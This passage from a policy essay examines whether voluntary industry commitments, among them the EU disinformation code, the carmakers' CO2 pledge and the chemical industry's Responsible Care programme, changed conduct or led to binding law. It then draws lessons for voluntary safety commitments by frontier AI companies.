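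The EU adopted the Digital Services Act the same year. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to elections. Platforms that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 1 July 2025 the Code became an official code of conduct under the Act. Companies can still choose not to sign, but a very large platform that signs must have an independent auditor check each year whether it keeps its commitments. Breaking the Code does not in itself lead to a fine, though following it can help a platform show that it is reducing its risks.

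Twitter left the Code in May 2023, before the change. It still had to obey the Act, and the Commission opened proceedings against the company, by then called X, in December 2023. Google stayed but told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not commit to adding fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. Companies can therefore commit to less as a promise gains legal force, because they read the wording more carefully when an auditor will check their compliance.

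### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The Obama administration proposed seven privacy rights for consumers in 2012. Companies would at first follow them through voluntary codes of conduct, and Obama said he would work with Congress to turn them into law. In 2015 the administration published a draft bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them.

Industry groups said the draft would hold back innovation, while consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. According to Liu, no one in Congress sponsored or formally introduced it.

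Liu's explanation is that the government had nothing to withhold. It could promote the NIST framework by threatening an agency's budget, but it wasn't Facebook's customer and didn't pay for Google's computers. This is probably part of the reason, but Republicans also controlled both chambers of Congress in 2015 and had little reason to pass Obama's bill.

Critics of Obama's draft privacy bill disliked it for opposite reasons, and they weren't satisfied with the voluntary codes either, so the codes don't seem to have displaced legislation. The dispute over state privacy laws closely resembles the one over federal AI bills, and the states acted first in both cases. California passed its own consumer privacy law in 2018, while Congress still had no general privacy law ten years after the draft.

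### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The industry wanted to avoid threatened EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

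The results below come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010), in grams per kilometre.

| Makers | 2000 | 2003 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

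The European makers made about three-quarters of the promised cut, missing their target by 12.3 grams. They had beaten their interim target of 165 to 170 grams in 2003, so the scheme seemed on track halfway through. After that, they needed to cut about 4.5 grams a year, but until 2007 they cut only about 1.4 grams a year.

The promise covered the industry's average emissions, so if the average was too high, no single company had broken it. Outsiders also had trouble following what companies were doing. IEMA's *Carmakers fail to deliver on CO2 cuts fuel consumption* (2006) reports that the manufacturers supplied the emissions figures themselves until 2003, and quotes a critic who complained that nobody knew how they planned to reach the target.

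The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in April 2009. The campaign group Transport & Environment argues in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the broken promise inspired the binding limits. Emissions from European makers' cars fell by 11.9 grams between 2007 and 2009, almost as much as in the previous seven years. Carmakers were preparing for the law, but the fall can't all be credited to it, because there was also a recession, oil prices had been at record highs, and several countries had started taxing cars by their emissions.

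The new limit was 130 grams, and each manufacturer received its own target based on the weight of its cars. Manufacturers that missed their target faced a fine for every excess gram on every car sold. But the limit applied to only 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. The Commission calculated that the industry on average had already met the 2012 stage in 2009. It also admitted that the EU would probably miss its older goal of 120 grams by 2012.

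The carmakers' promise may have both delayed a law and helped shape it. The EU waited eleven years for a binding limit, although nobody can show that it would have passed one in 1998 without the promise. When it legislated, it described its method of measuring emissions as "consistent with the approach under the voluntary commitments".

### Did the chemical industry's pledge reduce pollution?

The best evidence on whether pledges change conduct comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public did not distinguish much between chemical companies. Every member had to adopt the programme's principles and more than 100 management practices.

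The programme gave companies guidance on managing pollution but set no targets for reducing it. Members graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when researchers studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

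Members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the public's attention to companies outside it.

But companies chose whether to join, and those that did were larger, better known and dirtier than others in their industry. If dirty plants are harder to clean up, members could have improved slowly even if the programme helped them. If companies joined because they already planned to clean up, a simple comparison with non-members would overstate the programme's effect.

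King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence. They urge caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it didn't help.

### Later studies of Responsible Care

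Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, took a different approach to the problem of who joins. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant itself. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join Responsible Care, which would also bring in its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme.

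Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate assumes that a company doesn't use what it learns at one plant to reduce pollution at another. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution per worker, while the published version found a 15.1% rise in pollution intensity. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found an average improvement.

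The same researchers found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69% (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). When they used a second method, matching members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

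This difference may be because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people and is harder to notice. If so, AI companies may be better at keeping promises to prevent theft of their models than promises about harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

Andrew King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that self-regulation works best with penalties and impartial checks. He said the industry had added both after his study, and he thought they had helped. The industry had similarly said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced its old codes.

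The evidence on outside checks is less encouraging. Responsible Care required third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions on average, though it could have missed a small one. Certifiers who check whether a company has a good management system may not learn whether it pollutes less, and the Accord's auditors could have the same problem.

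### What happened when companies were only invited

Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, review studies of other American environmental schemes and find mixed results. An early study of one federal programme on toxic chemicals found that participants cut emissions by more than other companies, but later studies found little difference. Participants could count cuts they had made before the programme began. In another federal programme, on climate, the improvements disappeared after a year or two.

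Griffiths and colleagues studied an Ohio scheme that asked polluters to set voluntary goals. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest emitters, and 44 of them joined, along with nine others. They found that invited facilities cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. Companies may have taken the invitation as a sign that officials were watching them. Some of the fall could also have happened anyway, because facilities picked for unusually high emissions often have lower emissions later.

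This could matter for AI, because comparing companies that signed a promise with companies that refused would miss the effect of being asked to sign. Microsoft, for example, declined to sign the Accord but knows that officials and reporters will compare its safeguards with those of the six companies that signed.

### Four conditions

Four conditions might explain why some schemes led to binding rules or better conduct: a credible threat of law, a government that can use its purchasing or budgets, outside verification, and a body ready to enforce the rules.

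| Scheme | Threat of law | Purchasing or budgets | Outside verification | Body ready to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, for federal agencies | Not needed; the president could give orders | Yes | Yes, by inspectors general | Yes, the budget office |
| EU disinformation code | Yes | No | Weak at first; yearly audits for the largest signatories since 2025 | The Commission, under the Digital Services Act |
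| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | Weak | No | No | Only for companies that publicly adopted a code |
| Carmakers' promise | Yes, but distant | No | Partly; official emissions data came later | Not until the 2009 law |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Some; pollution laws already existed | No | Not for pollution | No |

There are too few cases here to tell which condition matters most. The carmakers missed their target despite the threat of a law, though they might have done less without it. The budget office's leverage was probably decisive for the NIST framework, but that leverage was over other parts of the government.

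For frontier AI in early December 2026, the threat of law is real in the EU and some US states but weaker in Congress.

The US government is a large customer for AI, which gives it leverage that it lacked over privacy, but it isn't known to have made its model review a general condition of purchase. This leverage is also weaker over research models that a company uses only internally than over models it sells.

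Outside verification has only partly begun, because most audits under the Accord and the Illinois law have not happened yet. The European Commission and California's attorney general can enforce their jurisdictions' laws, but no agency enforces the Accord.

### Why AI may turn out differently

The carmakers could sensibly set a target ten years ahead because engineers knew how to measure a car's emissions and those emissions changed slowly. AI companies have no equivalent measure of danger, and a test that is useful for one model may be too easy for the next.

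Legislators have moved faster on AI than in some of these cases. California passed SB 53 about 26 months after the first White House commitments, compared with three years for the NIST framework and eleven for the carmakers. That may still be too slow if AI models change several times before a law takes effect.

The small number of leading AI companies could make promises easier to keep. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a safety body set up by American nuclear power companies, which had far fewer members and which one scholar considered highly successful. The nuclear body twice passed its own assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. But nuclear companies faced less competition than AI developers do, so they had less to lose by being careful.

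Having so few companies also makes it harder to find out whether a promise worked. Researchers could compare hundreds of chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, using emissions reports that the law required from both. An AI scheme may have six signatories and almost no similar companies outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join at the same time, which leaves no outside group for comparison.
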